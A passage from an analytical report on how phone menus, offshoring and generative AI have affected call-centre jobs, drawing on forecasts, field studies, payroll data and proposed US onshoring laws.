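Most published figures come from companies with an interest in the result. Wilpon, who worked for AT&T, reports that Ameritech's system and AT&T's each automated about 95 per cent of the calls that were candidates for speech recognition. The share of all operator calls automated depends on how many were candidates. If 60 of every 100 calls were candidates, for example, the system would automate 57.

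The American retailer Sears began using speech recognition for calls to 130 of its stores in the 1997 holiday season and soon extended it to all of them. Sears estimated that the system, which handled about 150,000 calls a day, paid for itself in three months. This account comes from a TMCnet article by a product manager at a supplier. The article gives no cost per call, and both Sears and the supplier had reason to present the purchase as a success.

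The rate of roughly 80 per cent that Gans and colleagues give for banks comes from an academic review, not from a vendor. But a bank's menu may handle many calls that customers would not have made if they had to wait for an agent. A customer who can check a balance in a minute may do so every week. Counting those calls as work taken from employees would overstate the number of jobs lost.

Independent measurements of cost per call are even scarcer. AT&T's figures work out to a saving of about 23 cents per recognition attempt ($300 million divided by 1.3 billion), or 46 cents for a call with two attempts. This is a rough average from a company describing its own success, and it applies to short, simple calls, so a bank or an airline could not safely use it to estimate its own savings.

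### What nobody knows about the displaced staff

No study of IVR matches the census research on telephone operators, which relied on cities having different cutover dates. Phone menus had no such dates, and one call centre may serve the whole country, so data from its local labour market may miss some of the effects. As a result, nobody can say how many call-handling workers lost their jobs to phone menus, how long they were out of work, or what they earned afterwards.

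AT&T's records give some idea of how workers left, but not of where they went. The company eliminated about 133,000 union jobs of all kinds between 1984 and 1992. Based on the figures in Keefe and Batt, about 47 per cent of these cuts came through layoffs, 34 per cent through voluntary severance and only 19 per cent through normal turnover. The average unionised AT&T worker in 1991 was 43 years old with 18 years' service, and 87 per cent of those surveyed wanted to keep their current job until they retired. Attrition could therefore shrink this workforce much less than it could the mostly young operator workforce of the 1920s.

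The severance terms were at least better than what most operators had received in the 1920s and 1930s. *Adjusting to Automation*, a Broadstreet blog post by one of the two economists behind the census study, describes operators left to fend for themselves despite the company's talk of retraining. In 1992 AT&T made specific offers, and a union contract protected seniority. It is unknown how many operators took another job at the company and how many took the severance.

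Starley's experience suggests that even a good outcome could take years. In 1996, about two years after she lost her job, AT&T rehired her as a temporary worker at a new customer service centre in Syracuse. By the start of 1997, 58 of the 100 temporary workers there had become permanent, and her contract restored credit for 22 years' service. She found the pace of the work physically punishing and later left for a better-paid customer service job at NYNEX.

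She moved into a growing occupation, and other operators may well have done the same. But she was one of six people Rudolph chose for a book, and all six eventually made a successful transition. The other 42 temporary workers in Syracuse had not become permanent by early 1997, and the union's review does not record what happened to them.

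## Call-centre offshoring, its forecasts and its partial reversal

Phone menus took over the simplest calls. Many companies cut the cost of calls that still needed a person by hiring staff in countries with lower wages. Customers dialled the same number and had nothing new to learn or buy, so offshoring avoided one of the obstacles that had slowed the dial telephone. In the early 2000s, forecasters expected millions of American service jobs to move abroad by 2015.

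### How a company moves its calls abroad

An automatic call distributor, which sends each caller to an available agent, works just as well if the agent is on another continent. The company needs an affordable international line for the call and a data link for the customer's records. Both became much cheaper in the 1990s. India and the Philippines also had many English-speaking graduates who would work for far less than American agents earned.

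Forrester, an American research firm, reported in 2004 that most companies tried small projects first and learned to manage staff at a distance before sending more work. Some hired Indian contractors such as Wipro and Infosys, or American ones such as IBM and Accenture that were expanding in India. Others opened their own offices abroad, known as captive centres, which meant they did not have to wait for a contractor to build up its skills. Only 5 per cent of the 1,000 largest American companies were offshoring work wherever they could.

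In an earlier Forrester study of outsourcing in general, companies that had tried outsourcing complained of inflexible contracts, difficulty managing contractors and a lack of ways to measure their performance.

The savings were large enough to outweigh a good deal of trouble. John McCarthy, who led Forrester's research, put them at up to 50 per cent, according to a news report by Mahalingam. That was probably near the upper limit for a call centre. Suppose that running a centre at home costs 100, of which staff account for 65, and that an hour of an agent's time abroad costs a quarter as much. If calls take 20 per cent longer and the company spends an extra 10 on managers and international lines, the new cost is:

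35 + (65 × 0.25 × 1.2) + 10 = 64.5

The company saves about 35 per cent, and would still save more than 20 per cent even if every call took twice as long as it does at home.

Yet most call centres in the survey by Holman and colleagues served their own country or region. Language is one likely reason. A British bank could find English speakers in India, but a Danish bank would have struggled to find Danish speakers in any low-wage country. Forrester therefore expected Britain to lead when it forecast that 1.2 million European jobs would move abroad by 2015.

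### Forrester's forecast of 3.3 million jobs

In 2002 McCarthy projected that 3.3 million American service jobs and $136 billion in wages, or about $41,000 a job, would move abroad by 2015. The total included programmers and back-office staff as well as call-centre agents. McCarthy said most of these would be existing jobs rather than new ones.

Forrester revised the forecast in May 2004. The table compares the two versions, using Mahalingam's report for the earlier figures for 2000 and 2003.

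| End of year | Earlier figure | 2004 revision |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2000 | 100,000 | – |
| 2003 | about 400,000 | 315,000 |
| 2005 | 588,000 | 830,000 |
| 2015 | 3.3 million | 3.4 million |

Forrester estimated that about a fifth fewer jobs had moved offshore by the end of 2003 than it had expected. It still raised its forecast for 2005 by about 40 per cent, which required the total to grow by 62 per cent a year for two years. After that, the total would need to grow by only 15 per cent a year to reach 3.4 million jobs by 2015.

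McCarthy had first described a different path. In Datamation's *Nearly 1 Million IT Jobs Moving Offshore*, he expected an early wave, a two-year slowdown while executives took stock, and then an acceleration from 2005. The revision put the fastest growth at about the time he had expected the slowdown. Although the short-term outlook changed greatly, the figure for 2015 hardly moved, and Forrester attributed that small change to new government data on the number of jobs in each occupation. This suggests that the long-term figure depended more on an assumed end point than on evidence of how fast jobs were moving.

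Forrester surveyed companies, interviewed executives, received briefings from suppliers and visited India four times. It then graded occupations by how easily they could move offshore and assumed a growth curve for each grade. The people it consulted knew the business, but some of them were selling offshore services. Its figures for past moves are also estimates rather than counts.

The 3.4 million jobs that Forrester expected to be lost over 15 years would be only 6 to 7 per cent of the jobs in the affected occupations. This share is based on its forecast that 830,000 jobs would have moved by 2005, which would be 1.6 per cent of the jobs in those occupations and implies a total of about 52 million.

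The research firm Datamonitor expected the number of call-centre agents in offshore and nearby foreign centres to grow by 22 per cent a year between 2002 and 2007, or 2.7-fold overall. That growth rate could alarm readers, but according to destinationCRM's *Report Debunks Outsourcing Exodus Concerns*, these agents were only a small fraction of the world's total. Datamonitor also expected domestic contractors to grow, from 442,000 agents to 576,000.

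### Which jobs could move?

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder estimated how many American jobs people abroad could do within a decade or two. He did not forecast how many would leave, but he expected only a fraction of the vulnerable service jobs to go, just as companies still made many goods in the United States after decades in which they could have made them elsewhere.

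Blinder judged how easily a job could move abroad by whether a worker could deliver the service electronically over a long distance with little or no loss of quality. A call-centre agent can do this, but a child carer cannot, however low the wage abroad. Skill matters much less, since Blinder found almost no correlation between how easily a job could move and the education or pay of the people who did it.

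He and a research assistant read official descriptions of 817 occupations and sorted them with up to three questions:

1. Must the worker be at a particular place in the United States? If so, the job cannot move.
2. If not, must the worker be near colleagues or equipment? If not, the job is highly offshorable.
3. If the worker does have to be near them, must the whole unit be in the United States? The answer separates factory work, which can move as a unit, from jobs such as shipping clerk.

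They then gave each occupation a score.

| Category | Score | Jobs | Examples |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 8.2 million | Programmers, telemarketers, reservation agents |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 20.7 million | Most factory workers, credit analysts |
| Hard to offshore | 26–50 | 8.8 million | Shipping clerks, radio announcers |
| Virtually impossible to offshore | 0–25 | 92.6 million | Child carers, doctors, taxi drivers |

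Blinder's widely quoted range of 22 to 29 per cent of all jobs comes from counting either the top two categories or the top three. The scores only rank occupations, so a score of 95 does not mean that a job has a 95 per cent chance of moving offshore.

Telephone operators and telemarketers both scored 95. Customer service representatives were harder to place, because some work by telephone and others travel to meet customers, so Blinder divided them equally among the four categories. His total of 516,925 representatives, with 129,231 in each category, seems to be a mistake. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had counted about 1.9 million in 2002, and four times Blinder's total is 2.07 million, so he may have divided by four twice. Correcting this would add almost 390,000 representatives to the highly offshorable group but would raise his estimate for the whole economy by less than one percentage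 point.

#### How far can two people agree?

Blinder knew that another person might score the jobs differently, so he hired a human resources specialist to rate 799 occupations without seeing his results. They agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 cases, or 73 per cent. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since both of them thought most jobs had to stay. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

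κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.735 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.44

Blinder reports a kappa of 0.79, but the counts in his table give 0.44. Among the jobs that both raters thought could move offshore, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38. Informed people can therefore disagree a good deal about which jobs are vulnerable, even when they use the same descriptions and similar criteria.

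Blinder also tried a formula that scored jobs by how much they involved selling, caring for people or dealing with the public. It did worse, ranking telemarketers 208th out of 259 occupations for ease of offshoring, presumably because it did not distinguish selling by telephone from selling in person.

### Did the vulnerable jobs disappear?

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), the economist Adam Ozimek matched Blinder's scores from 12 years earlier with census survey data on 414 occupations. He found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth over the previous decade. The result held in several versions of the analysis, including one that gave more weight to large occupations.

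The share of American workers who worked at home rose from 3.3 per cent in 2000 to 5.2 per cent in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations that Blinder had considered easiest to offshore. His scores were thus a reasonable guide to which work people could do at a distance, but they did not predict whether employers would choose workers in the United States or abroad.

Ozimek did this research for Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, which had an interest in a favourable conclusion. His main result is nonetheless plausible, and official forecasters had expected something like it. Blinder noted in 2007 that the government's job projections for 2004 to 2014 had almost no correlation with his scores. He was therefore wary of the projections, since vulnerable occupations might grow more slowly than the government expected, but in Ozimek's data they did not.

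That is strong evidence against a general collapse of the vulnerable occupations. It is much weaker evidence that nobody lost a job to offshoring, because demand for a service can grow while some of the work moves abroad. The formula for call-handling jobs needs only one more term to include this:

L = V(1 − a)(1 − o)h

Here L counts only jobs at home, and o is the share of the remaining staff work that goes abroad. Contacts (V), the automated share (a) and staff time per remaining contact (h) are as before. If o had risen from 2 to 20 per cent between 2002 and 2022 and nothing else had changed, the number of jobs at home would have fallen by 18 per cent. The number of American customer service representatives actually grew by about half over those years, so on this assumption the total amount of staff work, at home and abroad, must have grown by 84 per cent.

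Ozimek's comparison also covers hundreds of occupations, only a few of which involve answering customers' calls. Growth in many of the others, such as programming, had causes that did not apply to call-centre work.

Employment abroad increased. The Indian industry grew from 171,500 workers in March 2003 to well over a million by 2022. The Philippine industry association counted about 1.57 million workers that year, most of them in call centres. These totals include people doing accounting and other office work, and some of the workers serve customers in Australia, Britain or their own country.

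The growth in jobs abroad does not show how many American jobs were lost. A company may hire three agents in Manila to replace two at home, because calls take longer or because it can now afford to answer at night. It may also offer telephone help that it would never have paid for at American wages. Without an official count of the jobs that moved, nobody can say whether Forrester's forecast of 3.3 million was too high or too low. But the evidence does contradict the common reading of the forecast, that vulnerable occupations would shrink as the jobs left.

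### What happened to the workers who lost their jobs

Studies of the whole economy have found that offshoring creates jobs as well as removing them. Wright (2013) estimated that both effects on American workers were substantial between 2001 and 2007 but roughly cancelled out. Companies that move some tasks abroad become more productive and may then expand at home.

When companies move work offshore, the new jobs they create at home do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. *Do multinational firms export jobs?* (Oldenski, 2019) reports that most American companies that increase their offshoring also hire more people in the United States. Workers with more education gain, while those with less education and those doing routine tasks are more likely to lose their jobs or take lower pay. Many call-centre agents do routine work, but the paper does not measure what happened to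 them specifically.

The evidence on wages is mixed too. Blinder found that the 5.7 million most offshorable jobs paid about 14 per cent less in 2004 than other jobs requiring similar education. He suspected that the possibility of foreign competition was already holding wages down, but low pay could have other causes, and he had no earlier figures to test whether it had fallen. *Alternative measures of offshorability*, a later household survey that he conducted with the economist Alan Krueger, found that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or on the chance of being laid off.

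Government records are a poor way to follow call-centre workers because the official survey of displaced workers has no question about whether the work went abroad. An agent whose job went to Manila therefore looks the same in the data as one whose employer went bankrupt.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits, is more informative because officials had to decide whether foreign trade had caused each layoff. But it was mainly for people who made goods until Congress opened it to service workers in 2009, after the first wave of call-centre moves. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. Its records also leave out layoffs for which nobody applied and all jobs lost through attrition.

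These gaps make it harder to test the claim that displaced service workers find comparable work. The census allowed researchers to compare telephone operators by age, later occupation and pay, but neither government source allows this for call-centre agents.

### Companies that brought calls back

Longer calls alone rarely lead a company to bring the work back. In the earlier example, the foreign centre remained cheaper even when every call took twice as long. Losing customers is a greater risk, and the cost depends on how much each customer is worth.

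Suppose the company in that example receives a million calls a year and used to spend $5 on each. Moving the calls abroad saves it almost $1.8 million a year. If each customer who leaves would have brought in $500 of profit, the saving disappears once about one call in 280 drives a customer away. If each would have brought in only $50, it disappears at about one call in 28. Companies should therefore be quickest to bring back calls from their most valuable customers.

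In November 2003 the computer maker Dell stopped sending US technical support calls about two of its business product lines to Bangalore and sent them to centres in Texas, Idaho and Tennessee instead. Dell said that customers had been unhappy with the service. But its offshoring as a whole was growing. Home users' calls continued to go to India, and in 2006 Michael Dell announced plans to double the company's Indian workforce to 20,000.

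AT&T set a larger target in 2006, to return 5,000 customer service jobs from India, but by March 2008 it had returned only about 1,400. Its chief executive, Randall Stephenson, said the company was having trouble finding enough people with the right skills. The claim is hard to assess without knowing what AT&T offered to pay, but it illustrates a practical obstacle to bringing jobs back. The experienced agents had found other jobs or retired, so a company would have had to recruit and train new ones.

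AT&T kept using foreign call centres. In 2015 it settled a case with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, which had found that call-centre staff in three foreign countries had obtained and sold information needed to unlock stolen phones.

Delta Air Lines stopped using Indian call centres for sales and reservations in 2009, and its chief executive, Richard Anderson, said customers had not accepted them. The bank Santander moved its call-centre work from India back to Britain in 2011 and created 500 jobs in Glasgow, Leicester and Liverpool. It said customers preferred to speak to someone in their own country.

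In three of these four cases, the company's stated reason was customer dissatisfaction, which gives some support to the claim that poor quality can force companies to reverse course. But a company has good reason to present any return as a response to customers, even if the cause is higher wages abroad or spare staff at home. AT&T's 1,400 jobs and Santander's 500 were also few compared with an industry that grew to employ more than a million people in the Philippines alone.

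The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) says that some companies have brought call centres back to improve service and that many others still use foreign ones, but it gives no number for either group. In surveys it describes, customers of internet, television and mobile phone companies were less satisfied with the call centres than with anything else those companies provided. The surveys are evidence of bad service, but they do not separate calls answered abroad from those answered at home. In the individual complaints the agency quotes, one customer objected to a language barrier and another to agents who only read from a script, a fault that domestic call centres can easily have too.

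Such complaints may explain why politicians took up the issue long after most of the companies had moved. Customers of an internet provider may have only one or two alternatives, so they can dislike its service for years without leaving.

### Laws against moving call centres abroad

In March 2026 the FCC voted to seek comments on proposed rules for the communications companies it regulates. It suggested limiting the share of calls they could send abroad, requiring them to tell callers where the agent is, and letting callers ask for a transfer to an agent in the United States. Agents abroad would have to be proficient in American Standard English, and companies might have to handle calls involving certain sensitive information in the United States.

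The rules were still proposals in late 2026. Comments were due by 26 May and replies by 22 June, according to Potomac Law's *FCC Proposes New Rules to Repatriate Foreign Call Center Operations*. Business groups dispute the FCC's power to adopt the rules. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that none of the laws the FCC relies on gives it this authority and that no other commenter had seriously defended its position. That is an opponent's summary of the debate, but the FCC had itself asked for advice on how far its authority extended. The rules would not apply to banks, airlines or shops in any case.

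The Keep Call Centers in America Act would cover many more employers. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced it in July 2025. Employers would have to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad (Office of Senator Gallego, 2025, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section*). The department would put them on a public list, and they could not receive federal grants or guaranteed loans. An employer could get off the list by bringing the work back and employing at least as many people as the foreign centre had.

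Under the House version, agents would have to tell callers where they are and whether the company is using AI, and transfer callers to an American centre on request. The Department of Labor would also have to report on call-centre jobs lost to AI, according to *McDonald Rivet, Fitzpatrick Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Representative McDonald Rivet. But the penalties are for moving work abroad, so a company would not be put on the list for replacing its American agents with software.

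Neither version has become law. Congress sent the Senate bill to committee the day it was introduced, and the telephone workers' union, CWA, was still campaigning for it in October 2026, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Several states already have similar laws. Washington State requires employers with at least 50 workers to give 120 days' notice if they plan to move a call centre, or facilities that handle at least a quarter of its usual work, abroad. They then lose access to state loans and grants for at least five years, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *If you move call center work out of the U.S*. This penalty has little effect on companies that don't receive such funding.

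According to New York State's *List of Relocated Call Centers* (2025), an employer must give 90 days' notice if it intends to move an entire call centre or more than 30 per cent of its employees abroad. The law measures this by comparing the number of staff in the previous month with the average over the previous twelve months.

That test detects sudden closures better than gradual moves. Suppose a centre sends new work to the Philippines and stops hiring, so that attrition halves its staff in about three years. In any month, it will have only about 10 to 12 per cent fewer workers than its average over the past year, well short of the 30 per cent threshold if the test is read literally.

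## What field studies and payroll data show about AI in customer service

Payroll records show the gradual hiring cuts that layoff notice laws tend to miss, and economists now use them to look for jobs that AI may have eliminated. The best-known study of AI in customer service instead examined a tool that helps agents do their work.

### An AI assistant for 5,172 agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered customers' written questions for a large American software company. They studied an AI assistant that monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model far weaker than the models of 2026.

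Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it, much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities with and without dial service.

Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and solved a slightly larger share of problems. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, about 30 per cent. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best agents became only a little faster, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents with the assistant resolved about 3.2 issues an hour after ten months, compared with about 2.6 for those who never had it.

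Some of the improvement came from agents learning. When the software failed, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. The software also improved agents' English, mainly outside the United States.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found a similar split. The weakest fifth of agents replied about 12 per cent faster when they used an AI assistant. The strongest fifth replied about 9 per cent more slowly, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points.

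#### Why helping agents is different from replacing them

In the jobs formula, L = V(1 − a)h, the assistant reduced h, the staff time per contact. The automated share, a, did not change, because a person took part in every chat. A 15 per cent gain means the same number of chats needs about 13 per cent fewer agent hours (1 / 1.15 = 0.87). A centre that loses a fifth of its staff each year could make that cut in about eight months just by not hiring.

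Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not know whether the company did this, because they had no data on its wages, its total demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired. They point out that a company could respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by developing a system that replaces agents altogether.

The assistant also made the work more pleasant. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer of the newer agents quit. With fewer agents quitting, a company that wanted a smaller workforce would have to wait longer or dismiss people.

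Agents may have a worse time when a bot answers first. The blog MishTalk quotes a press report about a customer service worker at the telecoms company Lumen, who said customers were often in a bad mood by the time they reached her after talking to bots. Many of her colleagues had lost their jobs the previous year, as Lumen relied more on AI and fewer people used landlines. She was planning to go to nursing school.

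### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who studied the assistant, also co-wrote the most widely discussed payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and its August 2026 revision includes data up to June.

They rank occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could help do faster. They divide the occupations into five groups and compare employment in each since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Customer service representatives are in the most exposed group. The AI company Anthropic also ranks them second among all occupations in a measure based on what people actually use AI for, with more than 70 per cent of their tasks exposed, according to CMSWire. A high score does not mean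 that a job will disappear, because exposure includes tasks where AI helps workers as well as tasks where it replaces them.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed jobs. This does not mean that 19 per cent of the jobs had gone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report a fall of about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and a rise of about 10 per cent in the other three. The gap comes from dividing one by the other:

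1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19

About half of it is therefore jobs that disappeared, and the other half is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

Experienced workers show no such gap, and the economists find no widespread job losses. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly work alongside it.

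The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, tracks customer service representatives separately. In October 2026 it showed that their employment had fallen noticeably since ChatGPT's release among those aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and had grown in every older age group. People aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4 per cent of all jobs in the sample in late 2022, so even a steep fall in their employment has little effect on a national total.

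The dashboard follows about 25,000 companies that stayed with ADP for five years and together employed 4.6 million people in November 2022. This sample is poorly suited to tracking call-centre work, which often moves between companies. If a bank in the sample hands its calls to a contractor outside the sample, the jobs seem to have been lost.

#### Could interest rates explain the gap?

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make companies more cautious about hiring, and new recruits are often young. The fall in young people's employment might therefore have happened without AI.

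In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. When they split occupations into those more and less sensitive to rates, the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both halves. The test's weaknesses are that the interest-rate data cover broad groups of occupations and don't separate young workers from older ones.

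The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is harder to explain by rates alone.

When a company cuts hiring in every department, it also hires fewer young workers for exposed jobs. To remove that effect, the economists compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month. On this measure, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024, so they accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. By October 2025 the gap had reached about 16 per cent.

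Their August revision gave more reasons for doubt. Estimates that adjust for each company's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the exact method. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some exposed jobs were also falling behind before generative AI was widely used. The economists call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

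Offshoring is another possible cause of the gap in customer service. A company that sends its simplest calls abroad also stops hiring beginners at home, so its payroll looks like that of a company that gave those calls to a chatbot. The gap remains after an adjustment for remote work. That adjustment may remove some of the effect of offshoring, since work that can be done from home can often be done from abroad.

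### What Danish records add

The American study has data on which occupations AI could affect, but not on which employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) includes data on employers' use of AI in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, to take a survey in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied, and Denmark's official statistics office linked their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

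About 43 per cent of employers encouraged their staff to use AI chatbots, and only 6 per cent banned them. Otherwise similar employers often had different policies, so Humlum and Vestergaard could compare how workplaces that encouraged chatbots and workplaces that did not changed after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on total hours worked and could rule out an effect larger than 2 per cent. People who already worked at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots before ChatGPT's release did not lose hours either.

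Young people's employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, including customer support. But it did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The calculation below shows how much of the decline those workplaces could still account for. The estimates rule out a fall of more than about 0.33 percentage points in young workers' share of jobs at a workplace that encouraged chatbots. If every such workplace had seen a fall that large, the effect on the whole group would be:

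0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

The actual decline was about 0.6 points, so adoption at these workplaces could explain at most a quarter of it. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

The results for customer support alone are much less certain. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in employment there, but they warn that the margins of error for single occupations are wide.

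Their method also detects some kinds of job loss better than others. They asked employees about chatbots that staff use in their work, but a company can put an AI system on its website without encouraging staff to use one. A workplace that had closed its customer support department by June 2024, when they drew the survey sample, had no support staff left to question. A contractor could lose jobs because its client had adopted AI, even if the contractor had not. Each of these would make the effect look smaller than it was.

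The Danish records end in December 2024. In the strictest American comparison, the decline became noticeable only that year, so the two studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest. Neither study tracks agents after a machine takes over their calls.

### A shrinking world total and a growing Philippine industry

Call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak when the workforce data company Revelio Labs published its figures in October 2026. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* compares each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier. Employment fell in only the latest eight of the 70 comparisons, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

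The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment had followed the same trend as other office employment until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or fell while other office employment continued to grow. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely cause, but the comparison does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes specific to call centres.

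In the Philippines, by contrast, the contact-centre association reported 1.68 million full-time employees, up 4 per cent (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association said that AI was helping to create new services and kinds of job (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). Fortune went further in a headline above Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describing overseas call-centre employment as "still skyrocketing".

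Both sets of figures can be right, partly because one covers the world and the other covers a single country. If a British company closes a centre with 1,000 agents and hires 700 in Manila, the world total falls by 300 and the Philippine total rises by 700.

The two figures also cover different workers. Revelio Labs counts people in call-centre jobs, whatever their employer does. The Philippine figure covers a whole industry, including its accountants and other office staff, so it can rise while the number of agents falls. Suppose agents made up 70 per cent of the industry's 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 65 per cent of its 1.68 million in 2025. The industry would have gained 60,000 workers while the number of agents fell from 1.13 million to 1.09 million.

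Industry figures can also be confusing because a bank's own call-centre agents count as banking workers. If the bank hands their work to a Philippine contractor, the contact-centre industry grows even though agents answer no more calls than before.

The dates also differ, since the Philippine figures are for 2025 and Revelio's latest and steepest decline came in 2026. By July 2026, Philippine employment growth was slowing even as revenue continued to rise (Ammachchi, 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*).

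In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan warns that the industry's growth does not rule out an effect from AI, because firms may have cut some jobs while adding others and might have hired more people without it. The wider outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, originally aimed for 2.5 million by 2028 but has reduced its best case to 2.14 million. This lowers the growth it needs from 9.6 per cent a year to 4 per cent, close to the 3.7 per cent it achieved in 2025. Punongbayan thinks the old target may simply have been too ambitious, and that American proposals to restrict offshoring could also make clients delay expansion.

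### American counts and projections

The United States had 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job guide *Customer Service Representatives*, updated in August 2026. Contact Center Pipeline's *The Future* and Wagedex's *Career Outlook* include earlier bureau figures.

| Year of count | Representatives | Official projection from that year |
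|---|---:|---|
| 2022 | 2.98 million | 2.82 million in 2032 |
| 2024 | 2.81 million | about 2.66 million in 2034 |
| 2025 | 2.67 million | 2.52 million in 2035 |

Each time, the bureau projected a decline of about 5 per cent over ten years. The actual number fell by more than 10 per cent in the three years to 2025. By then it was already well below the level projected for 2032 and had almost reached the level projected for 2034. The bureau does not design these counts for precise comparisons between years, so the fall in any single year is uncertain, but the projected declines were clearly too slow.

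Some published figures exaggerate the decline. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a blog post by a company that sells AI agents, says that more than 218,000 jobs disappeared in a year. That matches the difference between the bureau's 2,814,000 for 2024 and CMP Research's count of 2,595,750 for 2025, which seem to come from different series. The bureau's own figures show a decline of 148,000 between those years, about a third less.

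Vacancy and pay data also suggest a decline. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that advertised vacancies in customer service were about 10 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, although total vacancies were above theirs. Pay in customer service had hardly grown since May 2025.

Contract call centres are part of the industry officially classified as business support services. Employment there fell by 3.0 per cent in 2022, 6.4 per cent in 2023 and 6.7 per cent in 2024, or about 15 per cent in all, according to FRED's *All Employees, Business Support Services*. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022, so it cannot have caused that year's fall. The decline was about twice as fast in the next two years, which is consistent with an effect of AI but also with more offshoring. Only about 8 per cent of customer service representatives work in this industry,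 and many more work in shops and insurance companies.

#### How much of the fall could happen without layoffs?

The bureau expects about 289,500 openings for representatives each year until 2035, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. That is about 11 per cent of representatives, so attrition alone could shrink the occupation by that much each year.

The actual decline from 2022 to 2025 averaged 3.6 per cent a year, so employers as a group could have achieved it by leaving about a third of openings unfilled. An occupation can therefore lose 300,000 jobs in three years without a matching number of layoffs. This agrees with the payroll evidence that companies cut hiring more than they increased dismissals. Some employers, including Lumen, did dismiss people while others were still recruiting.

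### Could cheaper service create more work for agents?

Some economists expect AI to increase demand for agents by making their work cheaper. Fortune (2026) linked call centres to the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, companies might buy so much more customer service at a lower price that they would need more agents, even though each contact took less of an agent's time.

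The argument depends on how much extra service companies would buy. The table below shows how much contacts would have to grow to keep the number of agents the same. It assumes that staff account for 65 per cent of a call centre's costs, that the AI is free, and that the contacts left for agents take no longer than before.

| What AI does | Change in cost per contact | Growth in contacts needed |
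|---|---:|---:|
| Helps agents resolve 15% more issues an hour | −8.5% | +15% |
| Completes 60% of contacts alone | −39% | +150% |
| Completes 80% of contacts alone | −52% | +400% |

When AI only assists agents, companies need the same number of agents only if contacts grow by almost twice the percentage that the cost per contact falls. That could happen in a growing business. When AI completes 80 per cent of contacts alone, halving the cost would have to bring in five times as many contacts, which would be even harder to achieve if companies had to pay for the AI.

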